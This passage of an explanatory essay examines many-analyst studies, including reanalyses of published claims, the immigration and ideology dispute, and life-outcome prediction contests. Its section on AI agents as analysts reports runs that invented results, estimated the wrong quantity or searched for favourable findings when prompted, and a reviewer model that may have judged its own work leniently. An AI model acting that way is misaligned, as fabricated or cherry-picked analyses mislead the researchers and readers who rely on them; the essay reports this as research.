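Suppose a city offers tutoring in some of its schools, and several analysts want to know whether it helped. They can part ways at four steps:

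- **Reading the question.** One analyst asks about the pupils who attended, and another asks about everyone who was offered a place.
- **Defining the variables.** A tutored pupil could be one who came once or one who came ten times. The outcome could be the maths score, the reading score or their average.
- **Cleaning the data.** Some pupils missed the final test. An analyst can leave them out or estimate their scores.
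- **Choosing a model.** The analysts must decide how to allow for the pupils' different starting points.

The last choice alone can reverse the result. Suppose two analysts agree on everything else and have data on 400 tutored pupils and 400 others. The tutored pupils' average score rose from 40 points to 52, and the others' rose from 50 to 60. The first analyst compares the gains, which are 12 points and 10, and concludes that tutoring added 2 points.

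Her colleague compares pupils who started with the same score. In both groups, pupils who start 10 points higher finish 6 points higher on average. He therefore expects an untutored pupil who started at 40 to finish at 54, but the tutored pupils who started at 40 finished at 52. He concludes that tutoring lowered their final scores by 2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, her estimate is about +0.13 standard deviations and his is about −0.13, and both are statistically significant by the usual test.

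She assumes that both groups would have gained equally without tutoring, and he assumes that pupils with equal starting scores would have finished equally. If the schools picked pupils for their low scores on the first test, his assumption is better, because some of those pupils had a bad day and would have scored higher the next time without tutoring. If the schools picked pupils from poorer districts, where scores start lower and stay lower, hers may be better. The choice between them depends on how the schools picked the pupils, and neither of them can tell that from the scores.

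Two definitions of a tutored pupil, three outcomes, two ways to handle missing scores and two models give 24 possible analyses. In a multiverse analysis, one team runs all of them and reports the spread. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that this method assumes every version is correct. The spread therefore depends on which versions the team considers reasonable. Averaging can also mislead, since the average of +2 and −2 is zero, a result that neither analysis produced. The method is more useful for finding which choices change the answer.

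Auspurg and Brüderl used it on the referee data. They settled on one question, whether referees discriminate, and ran hundreds of models. The results varied much less than those of the 29 teams, which suggests that the unclear question caused much of the original spread. Aczel and colleagues think unclear hypotheses probably contributed to their own results too, but they had no controlled test of this. Their analysts could at least consult the original paper to see what a claim meant.

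### What went with disagreement

Aczel and colleagues looked for patterns without running formal statistical tests, so the patterns are leads for further research. The clearest was that reanalyses agreed with the original study more often for experiments than for observational studies. In experiments, 44% of the new effect sizes fell within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28% in observational studies. Reanalysts unanimously supported the original claim in 47% of the experiments and 27% of the observational studies.

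The tutoring example suggests one reason. If the city had picked pupils by lottery, both groups would have started with about the same average score, and the two analysts would have got nearly the same answer. Random assignment makes some of the analysts' choices matter less, though more than half of the experiments still lacked unanimous support.

Analysts did not agree more when samples were larger. A larger sample reduces the error from studying only some of the people, but that error doesn't explain why analysts disagree, because they all use the same data. With 40,000 pupils instead of 800, one analyst would still find a gain of 2 points and the other a loss of 2, and both would be more confident.

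Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original about as often as those who rated it lower. This is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because most people rated themselves near the top of the scale. In another many-analyst study, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups analysed light-based recordings of brain activity, and reproducibility did vary with experience.

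There was also no sign that poor work explained the disagreement. Other volunteers rated the quality of some of the analyses. Of those rated acceptable and high quality, 73% supported the original claim, compared with 84% of those rated acceptable and medium quality. The medium group had only 25 analyses, so the difference could easily be chance.

### What preregistration can and cannot do

Original effects in the sample averaged 0.73 and the new ones 0.49. The original researchers may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both. The sampling may also have contributed to the gap, since SCORE took only statistically significant results, and an analysis that happens to give a large effect is more likely to be significant. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to shrink or remove the gap. Researchers who preregister a study publish their analysis plan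 before they see the results, which stops them from trying 24 analyses and reporting the most impressive one.

They do not expect preregistration to reduce the spread much. If both analysts of the tutoring scheme had preregistered their methods, they would still have found +2 and −2. Preregistration shows that an analyst did not choose a method for its result, but the method may still be wrong.

Repeating the study with new pupils would not settle the matter either if everyone used only the first analyst's method. If researchers used both methods each time, and one always gave a gain and the other a loss, they would know that the choice of method caused the difference and could look for the reason.

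### How to read the 74%

Five analysts per claim are too few to show the full range of reasonable answers. With more analysts, the share of claims with unanimous support would probably fall, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity.

The 74% could be higher or lower than the rate at which independent analysts would agree. The reanalysts had read the published paper, which may have drawn them towards its method. The organisers accepted this risk because hiding the method could also have hidden information needed to understand the claim. On the other hand, some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new. There may also have been mistakes in the original analyses or in the reanalyses, where reviewers judged descriptions of the work and did not check the code.

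The sample also left out papers whose data SCORE could not obtain or whose results it could not reproduce, and those papers might well have done worse.

Ariadna Angulo-Brunet, one of the reanalysts, called the results "very encouraging" in the UOC release. Jan Landwehr, another reanalyst, was more cautious. He said in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Conclusions Often Diverge When Hundreds of Researchers Reanalyze the Same Data* (2026) that major decisions should not rest on a single data analysis, just as they should not rest on a single study.

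Both readings are reasonable, because they suit different uses of a study. Someone who only wants to know whether an effect has the claimed direction can take some comfort from the 74%, and from how few reanalyses (2%) found the opposite. A government deciding whether tutoring is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect, which often changed with the analyst. Even unanimous agreement would not make a claim true, because faults in the data affect every analysis of it. All five analysts could have agreed on a wrong answer if the final test had been a poor measure of what the pupils had learned.

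## Whether analysts' beliefs steer their results: one immigration dataset

When analysts choose different methods, their choices may be close to random, or may lean towards the answers they hope for. Readers of a literature need to know which, because averaging many studies tends to cancel out random differences but not a shared bias. Since 2022 social scientists have been trying to find out using a single dataset on immigration and the welfare state.

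### Seventy-three teams test one hypothesis

According to a long-standing hypothesis, immigration weakens public support for social programmes. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test this hypothesis. Every team got the same survey answers from people in 31 countries about whether the government should provide such things as jobs, health care and housing. The teams also got two measures of immigration, the stock (immigrants' share of the population) and the flow (the net change in the stock).

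The organisers tried to remove the temptation to favour particular results by promising co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, and by requiring each team to submit a plan before running its own models. All the teams began by reproducing the same earlier study, which had found no effect.

The teams reached different results. Seventy-one teams produced estimates, from 1,253 models. A little more than half of the estimates did not differ clearly from zero, a quarter were clearly negative, and 17% were clearly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the stock and flow of immigrants, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and decided in 12 that it could not be tested with the data.

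Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 features that at least three teams had in common, from the choice of countries to the researchers' expertise and their views on immigration. The design of the models accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the estimates and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. A direct comparison also found no significant correlation between the researchers' attitudes and their teams' average results.

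The 95% includes differences among each team's own results as well as differences between teams. Most teams submitted at least 12 models, one for each pairing of six survey questions with two measures of immigration, and those results would differ even if a team worked alone. Between teams, the unexplained share was 82%, which is still large. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that differences within teams should not be read as disagreement between researchers. He added that the teams had really tested several hypotheses, since opinions on pensions need not change along with opinions on housing, and that most of the estimates lay in a narrow range around zero, much like those in the study the teams had reproduced. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed about the need for careful hypotheses, but said they had wanted to imitate a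 common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

### The same teams, sorted by their views

George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, suspected that ideology mattered more than these results implied. He reanalysed the public data and then worked with Breznau, one of the leaders of the first study. Their paper, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), revised that study's conclusion.

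Before seeing the data, the researchers had rated whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6. Nobody chose 0, and 7.7%, about a dozen people, chose 1 or 2. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members had chosen 5 or 6. They generally called it anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2.

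| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average score for methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0 (baseline) | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes. The averages differ in the direction we would expect if ideology mattered, but the gap between the two camps is only 0.033. After adjusting for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, which implies a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15.

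The camps differed more in their extreme results. The anti-immigration teams found a negative, statistically significant effect in 11.9% of their estimates, compared with 2.8% for the pro-immigration teams.

A gap of 0.085 is hard to interpret as an effect on voters. Borjas and Breznau read an estimate as the change in the probability of supporting social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On that reading, one estimate in ten implies that a rise from 10% to 15% would cut support by 35 percentage points or more, which is hard to believe. Breznau and colleagues had earlier described their estimates in standard deviations. It is safer to compare the gap with the spread of the estimates, where it equals a move from the 16th percentile to the 63rd.

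Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure;
- whether to use the stock of immigrants or the flow;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of people by country and year;
- whether to include every country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from each combination and treated that average as the result an analyst could expect from choosing it. Pro-immigration teams had expected results 0.058 higher than anti-immigration teams, which is 68% of the full gap. With another measure of ideology, the share was 54%.

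These percentages probably overstate what the five decisions explain. Where only one team used a combination, the "expected" result is that team's own average, so the calculation uses the team's result to explain itself. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this may have happened often. Borjas and Breznau also chose the five decisions, from 103 on record, after seeing which ones were associated with the differences between the camps.

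Other participants gave the scores in the last column of the table after reading descriptions of the models, without seeing the results. Political favouritism probably doesn't explain the scores, since the reviewers were mostly sympathetic to immigration but rated the pro-immigration teams lowest. They may have preferred conventional methods. Borjas and Breznau admit that an unconventional method could still be closer to the truth.

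### What to adjust for

In both rounds the question was whether α differs from zero in a regression of the form

estimate = α × ideology + controls + error

The two studies used different controls. Those in the 2022 study included features of the models, such as whether immigration was measured as a stock or a flow. In a hypothetical example, ten pro-immigration teams and ten anti-immigration teams choose between two methods, one that always gives +0.05 and one that always gives −0.05. Eight of the pro-immigration teams choose the first method and eight of the anti-immigration teams choose the second, so the camps average 0.03 and −0.03. But teams that use the same method get the same result whichever camp they belong to, so a regression that controls for the method will estimate α as zero.

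The regression correctly compares teams that used similar methods, but it leaves out part of ideology's effect if ideology influences the choice of method. In *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*, an opinion piece in City Journal, Breznau and Borjas wrote that teams with different opinions and similar methods had reached similar conclusions, but that the opinions might have shaped the methods. They are right that an estimate of ideology's whole effect should not control for the methods.

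That doesn't explain why the simple comparisons found so little. Neither the 2022 correlations nor the 2026 gap of 0.033 had any controls. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the gap becomes large and significant when they adjust for discipline. They defend the adjustment by arguing that a sociologist's training may affect both her politics and her methods, so leaving out discipline could bias the comparison.

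An adjustment of this kind can uncover a real effect. Suppose now that the twenty imaginary teams come from sociology and economics, with eight of the pro-immigration teams in sociology and eight of the anti-immigration teams in economics. Within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.08 higher than the anti-immigration teams'. But sociologists' methods give estimates 0.10 lower than economists' methods do, whatever the team's politics. The two camps' averages then differ by only 0.02, because the difference in training offsets most of the effect of politics.

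Statisticians call this suppression. Here it requires a coincidence, that the disciplines that attract supporters of immigration also teach methods that lower the estimates. Borjas and Breznau gave a general reason to adjust for discipline, but they would also need a reason to expect this particular pattern, because a weak association can become statistically significant by chance when researchers have many controls to choose from.

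### Four teams and eighty estimates

The critics in the third round were Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, the sociologists who had also challenged the study of football referees. They reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers and then examined the adjustment for discipline. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), they reported that this adjustment had in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that these estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis.

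Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by the discipline of the lead author and, for teams of two or three, the mixture of disciplines, which left some categories with a single team. The regression gives each category its own adjustment. When a category has only one team, the adjustment absorbs that team's average completely, so the team has no influence on α whatever it found. Its estimates still count towards the reported total of 1,253, so a reader would not notice this.

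When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that the four teams counted, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. It also lost significance when they constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates as in the 2022 study. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their wider check of 84 versions of the analysis. The effect was positive and significant in three: Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

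Borjas and Breznau had already run their own multiverse analysis, with 883 versions. They found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of 10%. So two pairs of researchers analyzed the same data, and one found the effect in almost all of its versions while the other found it in almost none. Neither percentage is very informative by itself. The 883 versions recombine the choices in the original paper, so a questionable category could have affected hundreds of them, and the 84 versions in the other analysis reflect Auspurg and Brüderl's view of what is reasonable.

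### The reply, and what survives

Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was false. The disagreement is partly about the word "error", since their *Supplementary Materials* (2026) describe the discipline categories openly and the categories need not have come from a typing mistake. But if the categories did remove the influence of four unfavourable teams, the result depends on that choice whether or not it was a mistake.

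They replied to the charge of fragility by saying that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and second-hand data, and that the critics had produced no new evidence that called for a correction. They had indeed described their findings as exploratory and warned that the size of the effect was very uncertain. But they had also described the effect as robust across model specifications, and the critics dispute that claim.

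In the original paper, Borjas and Breznau reported similar results with two alternative sets of discipline categories. One set had 28 categories for the 71 teams, which makes it a poor test of the objection, because more teams are likely to be the only one in their category. The other used only the lead author's discipline and is a better test. Before anyone runs the regression again, it would help if both sides agreed on a set of categories that each contain several teams from both camps, though nine anti-immigration teams may be too few for that.

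In a version of the reply posted in June 2026, Breznau and Borjas (2026) turned the accusation of bias back on Auspurg and Brüderl, noting that the pair had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one. If half of all studies were robust, ten chosen at random would all fail about once in a thousand tries, but people who check published work don't choose it at random. They pick papers they already doubt, and may not bother to publish a check that finds nothing wrong. The record is a reason to look carefully at Auspurg and Brüderl's choices, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong about the four teams.

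None of this changes the wide spread of the 1,253 estimates. The claim that ideology produced part of that spread is much weaker than the original paper suggested, because it depends on a disputed adjustment and very few anti-immigration researchers. Ideology may still have made a difference, although the blog post comes close to concluding that it didn't. With nine teams in one camp, a fairly large effect could easily fail to reach significance. Someone who believed before 2026 that political views sometimes influence researchers' methods has little reason to hold that belief more or less strongly now.

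Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. The researchers' politics were not randomly assigned, so something else about the researchers could have influenced their results. It is also unclear which result each camp wanted. A commenter on the blog post observed that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state.

A little over half of the researchers had said beforehand that immigration somewhat reduces support for social programmes. The researchers' expectations had almost no correlation with their views on immigration law, and in Borjas and Breznau's regressions, these expectations had no significant effect on the estimates.

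### Catching mistakes in unexpected results

Researchers can randomly assign people an unexpected result, though not a political view. In one experiment, they tested candidates for research positions at a large international economic organisation. The candidates took a programming test in which a simple coding mistake gave some of them a result they would expect and others a surprising one. Candidates were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected.

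This resembles the way people judge unwelcome studies more harshly, but here the candidates were checking their own work. They didn't need to want a particular answer for this to happen, because people look for a mistake when a number seems strange and move on when it seems plausible.

Suppose analysts catch 50 of every 100 mistakes that lead to expected results and 60 of every 100 that lead to unexpected ones. If both kinds are equally common to begin with, 50 of the first kind will remain for every 40 of the second. This bias is modest and affects only work that contains mistakes, but it would not average out across a field in which most people expect the same answer.

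It probably had little influence on the immigration study, where the organisers checked every team's code. They found mistakes, and some teams' results changed when the organisers could not reproduce them. Most research projects have no outside check like this. Analysts working alone can get some of the benefit by testing their code on invented data with a known answer before they see the real result.

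### Giving the data to AI agents

An AI agent can do the whole job of an analyst in a many-analyst study. The agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and uses the output to choose its next step. Experimenters can vary a suggested belief while holding everything else fixed by giving hundreds of agents the same data and changing one sentence in their instructions.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did this in 4,946 runs with four language models from 2025, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used three datasets: the football referee records, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. With the surveys, the agents had to find out whether people's ideological labels and policy positions are more closely linked among those who watch more television news.

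Each agent had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a model and say whether the hypothesis was supported. Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed much of the ambiguity that Auspurg and Brüderl had blamed for the disagreement about referees.

The agents still disagreed. Their estimates about television news ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that passed a validity check. Like human analysts, they had chosen different control variables, regression methods and ways of combining election years.

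The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. A fourth asked the agent to find analyses within conventional practice that supported the hypothesis, and a fifth openly encouraged it to try many analyses to get a favourable result. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher with the fifth version than with the one that called it implausible, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial.

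Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference by comparison. Bertran and colleagues see a parallel with human analysts, whose prior beliefs had little association with their results in the referee and immigration studies. The parallel is suggestive, but a sentence in a prompt may not work like a conviction someone has held for years, and newer models may respond differently. The experiment is stronger evidence that deliberate searching can change the conclusion a great deal.

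The instructions still shifted the analysts' conclusions after a reviewer had removed faulty runs. The reviewer, another agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run and rejected about a third for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder instructions, and 53% and 57% under the two that asked for support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, 18%. It may have been the most careful analyst or a lenient reviewer of work that resembled its own, although it rejected almost half of its own runs under the strongest instruction.

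Breznau and colleagues needed 161 researchers to obtain their spread of results. One person with a few agents can now produce a similar spread privately and publish only the results she likes. If 30% of honest, neutrally instructed runs support a hypothesis, ten independent runs will include at least one supporting result 97% of the time. If she publishes only that run, a reviewer who examines it may find nothing wrong.

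Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers who use AI analysts report the whole distribution of results and disclose their prompts, as they would their code and data. They also suggest giving agents a published method and measuring how much the agents' results differ, which would show how much the method's description left unspecified. Publishing the prompt is not enough to prevent selective reporting, because a researcher can run a neutral prompt many times and report only some of the results. Readers also need to know how many runs the researcher made and the results of all of them.

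## One hundred and sixty teams predicting children's lives

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, so the 73 teams could compare their answers only with one another. Predictions about particular people are easier to judge because researchers can check them against what happened. In 2017 a Princeton-led group set up the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to find out how well researchers can predict the course of a child's life. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that 160 teams took part and none predicted very accurately.

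### The contest

The data came from a long-running study of families of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also tested the children, visited their homes and surveyed their teachers. More than 750 journal articles had already used the data.

When the contest opened, the study's staff had data from age 15 that they had not released to outsiders. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. For half of the families, they also supplied six outcomes from age 15 for training their models. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, using any method they liked. Predictions for some of those families counted towards a public leaderboard. The remaining families formed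 the holdout, and nobody saw scores for it until the contest was over.

The score was the mean squared error, which the organisers converted to a held-out R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from giving everyone the training average)

Suppose four held-out children have grade point averages (GPAs) of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, and the training average is 3.0. Predicting 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, a total of 2.5. A model that predicts 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.2 has squared errors of 0.64, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.64, a total of 2.0. Its R² is 1 − 2.0/2.5, or 0.2. Its predictions were on the correct side of the training average for two children and the wrong side for the other two, and its root-mean-square error was 0.71 points instead of 0.79.

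A perfect model scores 1. Scores have no lower limit, and a model that predicted 4.0 for all four children would score −1.6. The holdout matters because a flexible model with thousands of variables can fit its training families almost perfectly by memorising chance patterns that won't recur in other families.

### The scores

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best score for each outcome to two decimal places. The percentages in the table are the shares of training families in which the event happened, and come from *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*.

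| Outcome at age 15 | Measure | Best held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 11 questions about going without food, heating and so on | 0.23 |
| Child's GPA | Child's own report of grades in four subjects | 0.19 |
| Child's grit | Four questions about perseverance | 0.06 |
| Eviction | Yes or no (6% yes) | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Caregiver's job training | Yes or no (23% yes) | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Caregiver's layoff | Yes or no (21% yes) | 0.03 to 0.05 |

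For the yes-or-no outcomes, the mean squared error is the Brier score. Someone who gave every family a 6% chance of eviction would score about 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 would lower that only to 0.054.

The organisers compared the winners with a simple regression that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age 9. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many of the 160 were worse. The winners' scores slightly overstate their small lead, because the organisers used the same holdout data to pick the winners and to score them.

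Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, who won on GPA, grit and layoff, relied mainly on existing data-science techniques (*Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*). Matthew Salganik, who led the contest, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he had been "really, really surprised" by the results. He had expected machine learning and so much data to do better. When he asks audiences to guess the scores, people who work in machine learning often guess higher than social scientists.

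### Why agreement was not evidence of accuracy

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two submissions that differed most were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth.

That comparison shows less than it seems to, because a sensible model with little information makes predictions close to the average. Suppose two teams find completely unrelated clues about GPA, and each uses its clues well enough to reach an R² of 0.2. Each team's predictions then have only 0.2 times the variance of the real grades. The mean squared distance between the two sets of predictions is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 times the variance of the grades, while the distance between each set and the grades is 0.8 times that variance. The teams would appear to agree even though they used unrelated information.

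But if they had known different things, pooling their predictions would have helped. In this example, a plain average of the two would raise R² to 0.3, and a better combination would raise it to 0.4. Salganik and colleagues combined the submissions and got no substantial improvement, which suggests the teams had mostly found the same clues.

Agreement among analysts is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that their errors are independent. These teams all worked from one survey, so they all lacked any information it had missed. The size of their errors depended strongly on which family they were predicting and only weakly on which technique they used.

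### Irreducible error and learning error

The low scores have several possible explanations. The survey may have left out important variables or measured them badly. It may have included too few families to learn from, or the methods may have been weak. The children's lives may also have depended on chance events that nobody could have known about when the children were nine.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, sorted these explanations by splitting the expected squared error in two:

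prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the squared gap between a model's prediction and the true average for those people. If three children with the same recorded data have GPAs of 2, 3 and 4, the best single prediction is 3, which still has a mean squared error of 0.67. A model that predicts 2.5 adds a learning error of 0.25, for a total of 0.92.

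The word "irreducible" is a little misleading. No algorithm can reduce this error using the existing variables, but adding a variable that distinguishes the three children would. The error therefore reflects ignorance as well as chance.

The researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They chose many children whose GPAs were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and some whose GPAs it had predicted well. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual GPA.

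**Events after age 9.** The model predicted a GPA of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella, and she reported 1.50. After the last survey used for prediction, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. For Charles, the model predicted 3.15, and he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term being predicted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs again. A GPA averaged over several terms would probably have been easier to predict.

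Lola reported a GPA of 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. When she was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address in a better school's area and later housed her in their basement. The survey had not recorded this network of helpers. The interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have much improved the predictions, because what mattered in one family often didn't come up in another.

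**Measurement error.** At age 9, Hennessey said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. That answer did not distinguish her from a child whose mother was merely distant, and a model predicted a GPA of 2.71 when she reported 1.25.

**Too few cases and weak methods** produce learning error, which no single life can illustrate. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, fitting a model would mean estimating 500,500 quantities from about 2,100 training families. With so little data, even the best available method may give estimates far from the true averages.

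The interviews show that each source of irreducible error exists, but not how large it is. People looking back may give too much weight to a dramatic event, and some children in the study may have lost a parent without their grades falling. Lundberg and colleagues could not say how much of the 0.81 left unexplained for GPA was irreducible.

Adding families to the data reduces learning error but not irreducible error, while adding variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, since there is more to estimate. Salganik doubted that a 13,001st variable would make a big difference. He was less sure about the number of families, and said "who knows?" about what would happen with a million times more.

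### Predicting births with four million people

A Dutch contest has since come closer to answering him. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes its design, which paired a "wide" survey, with many questions, with "long" government registers that follow the whole population over time. Entrants used information up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

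Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, reported the results in September 2026. The survey supplied 987 people with known outcomes for training, and the registers supplied about four million. The organisers scored the 147 researchers by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) and recall (the share of actual parents the model found):

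F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |

The model using the huge registers had a lower F1 score than the model using the small survey. Part of the gap arises because births were more common in the survey sample, 22% against 15%, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But the survey model still scored above 0.59 after adjusting for this, and when both models predicted the same people, the register model had the larger squared error. The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A regression using those intentions alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models did better.

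Newer methods did not help either. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on life histories written as sequences of events. Another fine-tuned a language model on life histories turned into ordinary text. Both scored 0.57, just below the 0.59 of the winning model, which used an established method that combines many decision trees. The register contest closed in October 2024, so it does not show what later language models could do.

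Sivak and colleagues also point out that the best models scored three times as high as a basic demographic regression, which scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers. This comparison overstates the models' advantage. The regression predicted a birth only when its estimated chance was above 50%, which is rare when 15% of people have one, whereas several teams had tuned their cutoffs to maximise F1. Predicting a birth for everybody would have scored about 0.36 on the survey and 0.26 on the registers.

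The best register model improved little after about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model after about 1,000. As in the American contest, combining the top models did not help, and they tended to fail on the same people. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of those who had a child. For people with both kinds of data, the organisers improved F1 modestly, from 0.63 to 0.68, by adding the register model's predictions to the survey model.

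### How high is the ceiling?

Researchers can roughly estimate how much chance affects births, because medical researchers have measured the odds of conceiving in a given month and of carrying a pregnancy to term. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried continuously to conceive, and everyone else had a child only if contraception failed. They then predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and intentions, so that only chance could cause errors. For the survey, the best possible F1 was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%.

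The best real model, at 0.76, fell short of both. Better information might close some of that gap, but the simulation probably sets the ceiling too high because its couples didn't separate, lose jobs or change their minds, as real couples do. On the other hand, genetic or health data might help predict some of the variation in conception that was simulated as chance.

None of this changes the limit on prediction for the American children. F1 and R² are different scales, a birth within three years is a different outcome from a GPA six years later, and adults have some say in whether they have a child. Asking nine-year-olds what grades they intend to have at 15 would not provide similar help. Researchers also have no biology of grades from which to simulate a limit. The method in *As good as it gets?* doesn't need one, because any algorithm must give similar predictions to people with nearly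 identical data, so differences in their outcomes set a minimum error. But few families are nearly identical on 12,942 variables, so researchers would first have to choose a handful of variables to compare.

### Knowing averages and causes

The sociologist Filiz Garip objected to drawing gloomy conclusions from the American contest. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, Garip (2020) argued that researchers who cannot forecast each person's outcome may still describe groups accurately and identify causal effects, such as that of education on earnings.

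A simple calculation supports her view. Suppose tutoring raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations on average. A trial with 2,000 tutored and 2,000 untutored pupils would estimate that effect to within about 0.06, leaving little doubt that tutoring works. But whether a pupil was tutored would explain only about 1% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.01). Even several well-established causes of this size would leave most of the differences between children unexplained.

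So a low R² neither refutes nor supports the 750 articles. Claims about averages and causes need separate evidence. In the reanalyses of published studies, the estimated size of an effect often changed with the analyst. The contest is evidence against any claim that the known causes account for most of what happens to a particular child.

Salganik and colleagues considered Garip's reading possible, along with a bleaker one, that social scientists understand the life course poorly. They also suggested that existing knowledge may be correct but lack a theory of why lives are hard to predict. The Dutch simulation is a small example of such a theory, in which the biology of conception explains why two couples with the same plans can have different outcomes.

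Garip's defence is less useful to a judge or a child-protection worker, who has to decide about one person. Weak predictions can still help with some decisions. Of the people the Dutch register model predicted would have a child, 55% did, compared with 15% of people overall. That would be good enough for choosing whom to send a leaflet about childcare. The same precision would be alarming in a model for choosing which children to take from their parents, because 45% of the families it picked would be wrongly chosen. Salganik and colleagues recommend that before adopting a complex model, policymakers check whether it is accurate enough for the decision, and whether it beats a simple model or the experts who make the decision now.

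## Whether abilities of language models appear suddenly

Social scientists can describe groups of children much better than they can predict one child's life. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar gap. A model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. Its average error, the training loss, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that this pattern has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. It has been much harder to predict whether the next model will be able to add three-digit numbers or pass a law exam. The paper argues that many such abilities are "emergent", and researchers have disputed the claim since.

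### Two meanings of emergence

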